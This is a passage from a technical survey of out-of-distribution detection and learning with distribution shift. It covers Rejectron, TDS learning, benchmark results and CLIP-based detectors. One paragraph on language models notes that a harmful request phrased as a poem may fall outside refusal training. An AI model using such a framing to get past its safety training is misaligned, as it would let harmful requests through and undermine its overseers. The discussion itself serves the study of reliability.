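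The labelling rule must be the same for P and Q and must belong to a known class. Suppose the positive inputs form an unknown interval on a line, and the training data contain positives at 4 and 6 and negatives at 1 and 9. Every input from 4 to 6 must then be positive, and every input below 1 or above 9 must be negative. A learner that rejects only inputs between 1 and 4 or between 6 and 9 makes no errors, whatever Q is.

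If all the training examples are negative, a positive interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner can reject every gap that contains more than, say, ten of the unlabelled test inputs and call everything else negative. The positive interval fits in one gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors in the batch. A detector that fixes its rule before seeing any test inputs cannot give this guarantee, because an adversary who finds one image that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels can submit it thousands of times.

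Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled training data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no such classifier exists.

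The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If the accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a share ε of the test batch, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped, so these errors make up at most a share ε. Goldwasser and colleagues use the classical theory of generalisation to limit rejections on P. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the accepted region has a fairly simple description. Because this region also contains every training example, it very probably contains most new inputs from P.

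Deep ensembles also treat disagreement among classifiers as a warning, but they depend on separately trained networks happening to disagree. Rejectron searches for disagreement, which makes its guarantee possible.

The guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. With VC dimension d and n examples, the error bound shrinks like √(d/n), compared with d/n when there is no shift, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better. With d = 10 and a million examples from each distribution, their theorem guarantees that the learner rejects at most about 3.4% of P and errs on at most about 6.8% of Q. The guarantee also weakens more than in ordinary learning when no available rule is perfect. If the best rule errs on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee to keep errors and rejections below a constant times √η.

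They caution against using the method when the training data omit part of the population. For example, a gender classifier trained on light-skinned faces might reject mostly dark-skinned ones. In that case, they would prefer better training data or no classifier. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ learning to imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's actions. It lets the agent hand control back when its surroundings have changed.

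### Certifying accuracy or reporting a shift

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the best-fitting classifier in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole batch instead of single inputs. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner again receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and two conditions must hold with high probability:

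- If the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution.
- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The learner may therefore accept a shifted batch, as long as its classifier remains accurate on it. Suppose each input is a point in the plane, the labels change across a line through the origin, and the training data determine the line's direction to within 1 degree. The only doubtful inputs are those within 1 degree of the estimated line, which cover 4 of the 360 degrees, or about 1.1% of training inputs if these are spread evenly in all directions. The learner counts the doubtful test inputs and accepts the batch if there are few. It would therefore accept test inputs a hundred times as far from the origin as the training inputs if few of them were doubtful, although a distance-based OOD detector would flag them.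 Guérin and colleagues wanted monitors to respond to errors instead of distribution shift, and TDS learning provides a guarantee for that approach.

For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates:

1. Compute all moments of the test inputs up to degree k, and report a shift if any of them differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution.
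2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classify each input by the polynomial's sign.

Comparing training and test moments works if two polynomials of degree k enclose the correct rule, one always above it and one always below, and are close together on average over the training distribution. The average squared gap between the polynomials depends only on moments of degree up to 2k, so if those moments match, the gap is also small on the test distribution. The approach handles decision trees and combinations of linear classifiers when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniformly distributed bits, without any assumption about the test inputs. The required computation grows quickly, since inputs with 100 coordinates have about 4.6 million moments of degree up to 4.

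Certification can be much harder than learning. For convex sets in d dimensions with Gaussian inputs, known algorithms learn from unshifted data in roughly 2^√d time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that every TDS learner needs at least 2^d time, ignoring constant factors in the exponents.

If no candidate is perfect, the guarantee also includes a term λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single candidate achieves. They prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and nobody can estimate λ without test labels. If an adversary flips every test label, as in the UBC example, the inputs still pass every check, but λ is 1 and the guarantee allows any test error. New classes also raise λ. If a tenth of the test inputs are aeroplanes, every classifier of cats and dogs misclassifies all of them, so λ is at least 0.1 under a natural extension of the definition.

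### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that reporting that a batch has shifted (TDS learning) is as hard as picking out the unfamiliar inputs in it (PQ learning), although it seems much easier. The equivalence holds up to a polynomial factor when nothing is known about the training distribution. It was already known that an efficient PQ learner gives an efficient TDS learner, and they show how to turn an efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner.

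When a TDS learner rejects a batch of m test inputs, it has distinguished them from m training inputs. If the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the learner's behaviour must change noticeably at some step. That step gives a rule for telling a single test input from a single training input, and the rule beats guessing by about 1/m. The construction combines many such weak rules to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. The other regions contain almost only training inputs or almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner abstains in those with almost only test inputs.

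This theorem connects detection to generalisation more directly than the impossibility results do. Any general method that either certifies its accuracy on new data or reports a shift already contains, in effect, a detector for individual inputs. The theorem also carries a hardness result over from PQ learning. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution would solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades. Efficient algorithms therefore probably need assumptions about the training data. Alternatively, letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test data, makes PQ learning of linear classifiers efficient.

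The original TDS definition guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, which rarely happens in practice. One theorem in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers learners that must also accept shifts up to a tolerance θ. This requirement adds 4√θ to the error bound, so a tolerance of 0.01 adds 40 percentage points and a tolerance of 0.0001 adds 4.

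Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, addresses a gap between the error guarantees of TDS learning and ordinary learning. If there is no shift and the best candidate errs 5% of the time, λ is 10% and the standard TDS guarantee allows an error of 15%, while an ordinary learner would guarantee about 5%. Stavropoulos instead proposes a requirement called shift multiaccuracy, under which the learner's classifier may disagree with each candidate f on a share of test inputs no larger than f's training error plus ε.

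The learner can check this without test labels, and it yields a bound on test error. The classifier's test error is at most its disagreement with f plus f's test error, and therefore at most f's training error plus f's test error plus ε. For the best f, this bound is λ + ε. In the example, it still allows 10% error when there is no shift, but an efficient learner of this kind can be used to build one that reaches 5%. Stavropoulos thus obtains the first version of TDS learning that formally includes ordinary learning with imperfect candidates as a special case.

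### Which assumptions fit deep networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. They apply to networks that predict a number instead of a class, have a fixed depth, and use activation functions without sudden jumps. The test inputs may be anything, but the training inputs must be bounded or rarely extreme. This is realistic for pixel values, although the theorems for bounded inputs add a further technical condition.

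For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth, S-shaped functions), the running time is polynomial. For more general networks, it is exponential in a quantity that grows with the width of the first hidden layer and doubles with each further layer. With 100 units in that layer, three layers of weights and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithms also fit polynomials by a kernel method, so they certify their own predictions, not those of a network trained in the usual way.

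Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee has no such restriction on the kind of classifier, but it depends on the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a modern network, their formula requires about 80 billion labelled examples to limit rejections on P to 5%. Tightening the bound would not be enough, because a network large enough to memorise arbitrary labels can agree with h on all the training data and disagree with it on almost any new input. If the candidates included such networks, Rejectron would reject nearly everything in the test batch, including familiar inputs.

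The computational obstacle may matter less, because the hardness results concern the worst case and developers routinely train large networks to fit their training data almost perfectly. Whether unlabelled test data are available depends on the application. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an image platform that could run the algorithm once a day and send rejected images to human reviewers. A self-driving car could not use the algorithm this way, because it has to decide whether to brake before a batch of test data can be collected.

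Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are plausibly far apart in some deep networks, and detectors such as the Mahalanobis score rely on this. But the inputs have to be far apart in the features the network computes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it represented dogs much as it represented cats. Two sets of photographs can therefore be entirely separate as images and still overlap in the network's features. A detector that uses those features then has a minimum error, as in the Gaussian example.

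The assumption that the labelling rule stays the same is the hardest to reconcile with OOD detection, because it describes covariate shift, whereas most detection research concerns new classes. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives aeroplanes, no candidate classifier labels them correctly, so Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem does not limit the errors. Rejectron may still reject many aeroplanes, since candidates that fit the training data can label them differently, but it will accept those that nearly all such candidates label as cats. This agreement is more likely when the set of candidates is small, but a very large set leads the algorithm to reject familiar photographs as well. The designer's choice of candidates therefore largely determines which inputs the method treats as unfamiliar.

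## Whether detectors make classifiers reliable, 2021 to 2026

Learning theory guarantees detection only under assumptions that developers can rarely check for a deep network, so they judge detectors by experiment. For years each research group picked its own unfamiliar images and tuned its method differently, which made published scores hard to compare. It was also unclear whether a high-scoring detector made a classifier safer to use.

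### Near and far benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (2022) ran the same tests on 35 methods and divided the unfamiliar images into two groups. Near-OOD images differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. The far images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A survey, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), still uses these terms to describe the field's tests.

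For the larger 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues removed test images whose subject overlapped with a training class, since a detector should accept those. ImageNet was harder to handle. Its 1,000 classes are so varied that nobody could say by subject which other classes were "near", so they put the collections on which existing detectors did badly into the near group. Low scores on near ImageNet images are therefore partly a result of how they chose the group. These are some of their AUROC values:

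| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH, which simplifies a layer's activations | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method did best in every test. ASH led on ImageNet but did worst on CIFAR-10, and its lead on ImageNet disappeared when the classifier was a transformer instead of a residual network. A developer who picks a detector by its benchmark score therefore assumes that the benchmark resembles the application.

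Changing how the classifier was trained could help as much as changing the score. AugMix trains a classifier on blends of distorted copies of each image to make it robust to corrupted photographs. It also raised ASH's AUROC on near ImageNet images from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the 2023 benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran full-spectrum tests, which add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the in-distribution set. A good detector should accept these images. On ImageNet's near-out-of-distribution test, most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC, and softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Detectors tuned to flag new objects evidently flag new styles too. How much this matters depends on whether the classifier labels the restyled images correctly, which AUROC does not measure.

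Larger models have since improved the results, but they still accept many unfamiliar images. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes of the full ImageNet database. With softmax confidence as the score, a standard residual network accepted 77% of the unfamiliar images (FPR95), and the largest DINOv2 model, which learned its features from a huge collection of unlabelled images, accepted 56%. With the largest logit as the score, the figures were 80% and 45%.

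### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that were more accurate on the classes they knew also tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. They trained small networks on some classes of a data set, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used the remaining classes as the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for the unfamiliar ones. This figure pools easy data sets, such as digits, with hard ones, such as Tiny ImageNet, so it partly reflects that some data are harder for both tasks.

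Their ImageNet experiment avoids that problem. They tested networks of many designs, all trained on the usual 1,000 classes, on 1,000 new classes close in meaning to the known ones and 1,000 distant ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among residual networks of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues then tested whether better classifier training also improved detection. Longer training, more varied image distortions and softened labels raised the AUROC of plain softmax confidence on Tiny ImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%, above the 79.3% that the best specialised method had scored. When they gave one of the leading specialised methods the same improved training, it scored almost the same on average as a baseline that used the largest logit. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come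 from training better classifiers.

They explain the correlation through calibration. More accurate models should tend to be better calibrated, and a calibrated model's low confidence could then signal a new class. The last step is doubtful, since good calibration does not guarantee good detection. Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the correlation without it. For any detection score,

AUROC = accuracy × (AUROC on correctly classified ID inputs) + (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC on misclassified ID inputs),

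where both terms compare ID inputs with the same OOD inputs. Suppose correctly classified photographs outrank unfamiliar ones 90% of the time and misclassified photographs do so 50% of the time. At 60% accuracy the AUROC is 74%, and at 90% accuracy it is 86%, even if the classifier treats unfamiliar photographs exactly as before.

The results suggest a link between detection and generalisation, since the same changes in training improved both. But the link weakens when models differ in more than size. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet detected unfamiliar images no better overall than a residual network with 76%. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection improved almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%, after which the pre-training data mattered more. Models pre-trained on the full ImageNet database, which contains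 the classes treated as new, detected those classes far better than other models with similar test accuracy on ID data.

### Errors as the target

A detector can be perfect at recognising distribution shift and still be a poor guard against mistakes. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 photographs:

- 700 are ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, and it labels 630 correctly.
- 200 show cats and dogs at dusk, and it labels 140 correctly.
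- 100 show aeroplanes, so every label is wrong.

The classifier gives 770 right answers and 230 wrong ones. The table compares four ways of monitoring it. The last monitor responds to likely errors. It rejects 50 of the right answers, but only 90 of the 130 wrong answers about cats and dogs and 60 of the 100 aeroplanes.

| Monitor | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong decisions by the monitor |
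|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 230 (23%) | 0 | 23% |
| Perfect detector of any shift | 700 | 70 (10%) | 140 | 21% |
| Perfect detector of new classes | 900 | 130 (14%) | 0 | 13% |
| Imperfect detector of errors | 800 | 80 (10%) | 50 | 13% |

The perfect shift detector rejects 140 correct labels for photographs taken at dusk and accepts 70 wrong labels for ordinary photographs. If both count as mistakes, it makes almost as many wrong decisions as having no monitor. The imperfect error detector has the same 10% error rate among accepted answers but lets the classifier answer 100 more inputs. The comparison depends on these numbers, though. If the classifier labelled only 20 of the dusk photographs correctly, the shift detector would make wrong decisions on 9% of inputs, compared with 35% with no monitor.

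Guérin and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice by combining 27 unfamiliar data sets with two networks and six monitors. The data sets included altered images and deliberate attacks as well as new classes. They conclude that very good detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify the one that catches the most errors. They also got better monitors by fitting them without the training examples that the classifier mislabels, because a monitor fitted to all the training data treats those examples as safe.

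Engineers have adopted this view for camera-based aircraft landing systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy" for errors, and defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) chooses a monitor's threshold to detect errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an estimate if the network's internal representation lacks the features the output layer relies on, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. An unfamiliar object that produced those features would pass this check.

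Developers who judge monitors by errors must still guess which kinds of unfamiliar input to collect, and in what proportions, because they can count errors only on labelled examples.

### Softmax confidence under the new scoring

If errors are the target, the older methods look better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should accept an input when the model's answer matches what people expect and reject it otherwise. In practice they take human labels as the expectation. Their measure, the detection error rate, is the one in the last column of the table above:

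detection error rate = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) ÷ all inputs.

They applied nine methods to 45 classifiers and eight image collections. Four collections contained new classes, and the other four contained ImageNet classes in ordinary, corrupted, restyled or newly collected photographs. No method consistently beat softmax confidence by a significant margin. One of the classifiers was VGG19, an older image network. With a threshold that accepted 99% of the training images VGG19 classified correctly, softmax confidence had an average detection error rate of 31.8%. The rate was 33.7% for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, and 68.3% for ViM, which combines features with logits. With a threshold that accepted 95%, ReAct had a slightly lower error rate than softmax confidence, 21.2% compared with 21.8%.

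Zhu and colleagues also show how much a detector's measured performance depends on whether misclassified ID images count as familiar. Under the usual scoring, which counts them, the FPR95 of softmax confidence on a residual network was 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When the researchers counted only correctly classified ImageNet images as familiar, softmax confidence was 16.6 points better.

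The reversal makes sense because the standard measure penalises softmax confidence for giving low scores to misclassified images. Such a network misclassifies about 24 of every 100 ImageNet test images. A threshold that accepts 95 of the 100 can reject only five, so it has to accept at least 19 of the 24 mistakes. Softmax confidence tends to score those mistakes low, so the threshold has to be low, and many unfamiliar images then pass too.

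In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared methods from several fields that are all meant to catch wrong predictions but had rarely been tested against each other. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is calculated by ranking predictions by confidence, finding the error rate among the most confident one, two, three and so on, and averaging those rates. If five predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average is 0.20. Swapping the first mistake with the correct prediction just below it reduces the average to 0.13.

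Some methods change the classifier, so a lower AURC can come from fewer mistakes as well as from better ranking. ConfidNet, which adds a component trained to predict the classifier's errors, had been reported to give better rankings than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower, at 6.7% against 7.3%.

The table gives AURC for a vision transformer with two scores. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

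| Training data | Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, broad categories | unseen kinds within each category | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | familiar and CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | familiar and Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Wildlife cameras | familiar | 8.6% | 18.8% |
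| Wildlife cameras | familiar and new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |

The distance score did better on some new classes and worse on everything else, including new species photographed by wildlife cameras. None of the specialised methods in the study beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as mutual information, also showed no particular advantage under distribution shift.

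Earlier studies may even have underrated softmax confidence because of rounding. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the standard 32-bit format rounds many of them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With 64-bit numbers, the transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 85.9% to 94.9%.

### Selective classification with unfamiliar inputs

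These results support using one score to reject both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) assigns a loss to each accepted input: β if it is a misclassified ID input, 1 − β if it is OOD, and zero if it is correctly classified. The aim is to minimise the average loss over accepted inputs. The score therefore only needs to separate correctly classified inputs from everything else, whereas an OOD detector should separate all familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

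The two aims can conflict. On 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants and animals as the unfamiliar inputs, Xia and Bouganis found that the energy score detected unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence did. It did so by giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better than softmax confidence at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones, so selective classification got worse.

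Their remedy keeps softmax confidence and adds a second score, such as the overall size of the network's features, that matters only when it is unusually low:

combined score = −(1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−(k + 3))),

where k is how many standard deviations the second score lies above its average on familiar data. For a typical image, k is 0 and the last factor is about 1.05, so the ranking follows confidence. At five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An image with 90% confidence then ranks as low as a typical image with 20% confidence. Across many ImageNet-scale tests, this method consistently matched or beat softmax confidence. It has little effect on extremely confident mistakes, however. With the same unusual features, an aeroplane that the classifier calls a cat with 99.9% confidence still ranks level with a typical image at 99.2%.

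Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the form of the best rule. It depends on two numbers, the chance r that the label is wrong if the input is familiar, and the ratio g of the OOD density to the ID density at that input. A small extension of Chow's rule shows how they combine. If a rejection costs c, any wrong answer costs 1 and a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the classifier should answer when

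r + [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (1 − c) × g < c.

With c = 0.2 and π = 0.1, an input with a 5% chance of error is worth answering if g is below 1.7. If the chance of error is 15%, the input must look more familiar, with g below 0.56. Separate thresholds for doubt and unfamiliarity cannot reproduce this rule, because the limit on g depends on the chance of error.

The density ratio makes the rule hard to learn because it depends on the unfamiliar distribution. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, the task is not PAC learnable from ID data alone, much as Fang and colleagues had found for detection itself. Franc's group instead estimates the rule from ID data and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a developer could collect in deployment. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) offers one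 estimator for developers who have only ID data and another for those who also have OOD examples.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Xia and Bouganis still assume that a classifier's outputs and features can be used to tell when an input is unfamiliar. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID classes. Whether an input comes from another distribution depends on how probable it is under each distribution. Softmax confidence and similar scores instead measure whether the model is unsure which ID class to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. Li and colleagues blame the training objective for this mismatch, as they did for the network that represented dogs much like cats,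 and do not claim that detection is inherently hard.

Li and colleagues support this with experiments in an extended version of the paper. For distance scores, they separated two sources of error. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and attributed its remaining mistakes to features that did not distinguish the two. They then kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the two, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet networks.

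Much of the necessary information was in the features, but the distance score diluted it with irrelevant variation. Finding the useful directions required unfamiliar examples, and the directions differed between collections of these examples. Directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting both textures and photographs of plants and animals.

Scores based on logits failed in other ways. None did much better than chance at separating photographs of striped textures from ImageNet images, because the networks were equally confident on both. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

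They found similar failures in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs of sentences. The detectors accepted 95% to 96% of pairs built from image captions, the same share as for familiar text. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have been classifying them correctly. The result is therefore strong evidence that the detectors fail to detect shift, but weak evidence about reliability.

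They also consider the usual remedies. Larger models trained on more data learn more features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but on near-OOD images this separation improves very slowly with scale. Even for the largest model, the best available score did much worse than the linear classifier trained with unfamiliar examples. Adding a distance score to softmax confidence helped on textures but did not clearly help on the other two collections.

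The argument is that unlimited ID data would leave only one plausible set of weights. The disagreement that ensembles and Bayesian networks rely on would then vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, OOD detection got worse and approached the level of an ordinary network.

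Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a second set of images from outside its classes. The training loss becomes

loss on labelled ID images + λ × loss on outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target.

A ten-class network thus learns to give each outlier a 10% probability for every class. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this training improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also lowered accuracy on shifted photographs of the known classes by more than ten points. Teaching a network to be unsure about a wide range of images seems to make it worse at recognising familiar objects in unusual pictures.

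An explicit "other" class had a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### How far the objection reaches

The 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports outlier exposure more than Li and colleagues do. On near images, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% for CIFAR-100, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point. But the training outliers resembled one of the near test collections. On far images, for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure scored 89.0%, slightly below the 90.1% of plain softmax confidence. The method works when a designer can guess roughly what inputs will arrive, or can collect unlabelled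 inputs after deployment, as Franc and colleagues suggest. A classifier trained only on ID classes has neither source of data, so this evidence is compatible with the objection.

A better reply is to use richer features. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features from DINOv2 and compared it with an ordinary ImageNet network of the same size. The DINOv2 classifier did better in every detection test and was also more accurate. Results from 2026 suggest that features from DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, also improve detection with plain distance scores. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps.

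The pre-training images probably include the "new" classes, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark meant to measure how a model handles objects it has never seen. This overlap matters less to someone deploying a classifier of cats and dogs, who needs aeroplanes rejected and has no reason to keep them out of pre-training. It is still unclear how such a detector handles objects that are rare or absent on the internet, such as an unusual tumour.

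The argument against ensembles is also weaker than it seems, because the experiment with a Bayesian last layer does not settle how a varied ensemble would behave. For a single linear layer on fixed features, the ID data can determine the weights completely, in which case disagreement vanishes as data are added. In Young's example with the hidden bit, the models remain evenly divided about the unseen type of input even with unlimited ID data. Large networks fall somewhere between these two cases.

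Another reply is that the classifier's uncertainty may be the right thing to measure. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector confuses ambiguous familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Xia and Bouganis point out that this confusion is harmless if the classifier would have mislabelled the ambiguous images, since it should reject both kinds. This defence does not cover other failures, such as confidently labelling a dog as a truck.

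How much such mistakes matter depends on how often new classes appear. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of familiar inputs. If new classes make up 1% of all inputs, they cause about 9% of its errors, and even a perfect detector of new classes would not catch the other 91%. If new classes make up 30% of inputs, they cause about 81% of the errors, and a monitor that relies on the classifier's uncertainty about its known classes could miss most of them.

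## Language and vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

Large language models and vision-language models learn from much of the web, and most of their developers keep the training data secret. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether an input resembles that data or even appeared in it, whereas the developer of a cat-and-dog classifier can look through its training set. A photograph of an aeroplane is out of distribution for that classifier, but a vision-language model has probably trained on thousands of such photographs.

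It is also unclear which training data an input should be compared with. A language model learns first from a huge body of text (pretraining) and then from much smaller sets of examples (post-training) that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut points out that an input can be unfamiliar relative to the post-training data but not the pretraining data. A harmful request written as a poem might be such a case, because the web is full of poems but the examples of refusals may contain none. Plaut treats the model's uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift when nobody can measure the shift directly.

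### Comparing an image with a list of names

For images, researchers let the user decide what counts as familiar. The model they use most is CLIP, which has an image network and a text network. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, so that an image and its description produce similar lists of features. A user can classify photographs without any labelled examples by writing a phrase for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat". CLIP then picks the phrase whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the image. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of features, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

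*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) turns this classifier into a detector. It defines OOD images as those that belong to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the pretraining data contained. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP's knowledge is too broad for the older definitions, which are based on the training distribution or on what the model can generalise to. Under the new definition, a photo of an aeroplane is OOD for the list "cat, dog" and becomes ID when the user adds "aeroplane", although the model stays the same.

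A class name partly fills the gap that Hopcroft noticed, because it stands in for a definition of the class. But a name can be imprecise. Whether CLIP matches a lynx to "cat" depends on how people on the web described lynxes, and the user may have meant something different by "cat".

Ming and colleagues' score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest result:

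MCM = largest e^(similarity/τ) ÷ Σ e^(similarity/τ)

The sum runs over the class names, and the temperature τ is usually 1. Suppose the names are "cat", "dog" and "truck", and a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16 to them, while a photograph of an aeroplane has 0.28, 0.28 and 0.29. The aeroplane's highest similarity is greater than the cat's, but its score is lower, at 0.336 compared with 0.354, because it matches all three names about equally well. Similarities differ so little that a temperature of 1 works like ODIN's high temperature, and the score depends mostly on how far the best match is above the average. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the softmax step lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%.

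With a larger version of CLIP, MCM's FPR95 fell further, to 38.2%. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the larger model's image features, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.3% to 84.1%, but softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 53.7%, much worse than MCM's. The energy score had an FPR95 of 29.4% on the same classifier. The choice of score therefore affected FPR95 more than training on the classes did.

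### Names for everything else

Like softmax confidence, MCM can never fall below 50% when there are only two classes. NegLabel adds a large set of other words to the list of class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes these "negative texts" as approximations to the unknown labels of OOD images. The detection score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the user's own classes. Suppose an image of an aeroplane has similarities of 0.20 to "cat", 0.19 to "dog" and 0.25 to the added word "vehicle". At a temperature of 0.01, "cat" and "dog" together receive 0.9% of the total, so the detector flags the image.

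NegLabel adds thousands of words that are unlike the user's classes, and together these words act as an "other" class. The old difficulty of choosing examples for that class remains. If "cat" is one of the user's classes, the method may leave out "lynx" as too similar, though lynxes are among the images most likely to be mistaken for cats.

*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images each detector accepted as familiar (FPR95). The iNaturalist images show plants that are easy to distinguish from the ImageNet classes, while NINCO and SSB-hard contain near-OOD images.

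| Detector | iNaturalist | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary ImageNet network | 52.7% | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| MCM, with CLIP | 32.0% | 79.5% | 89.9% |
| NegLabel, with CLIP | 1.9% | 70.0% | 85.7% |
| DynProto, with CLIP | 1.2% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

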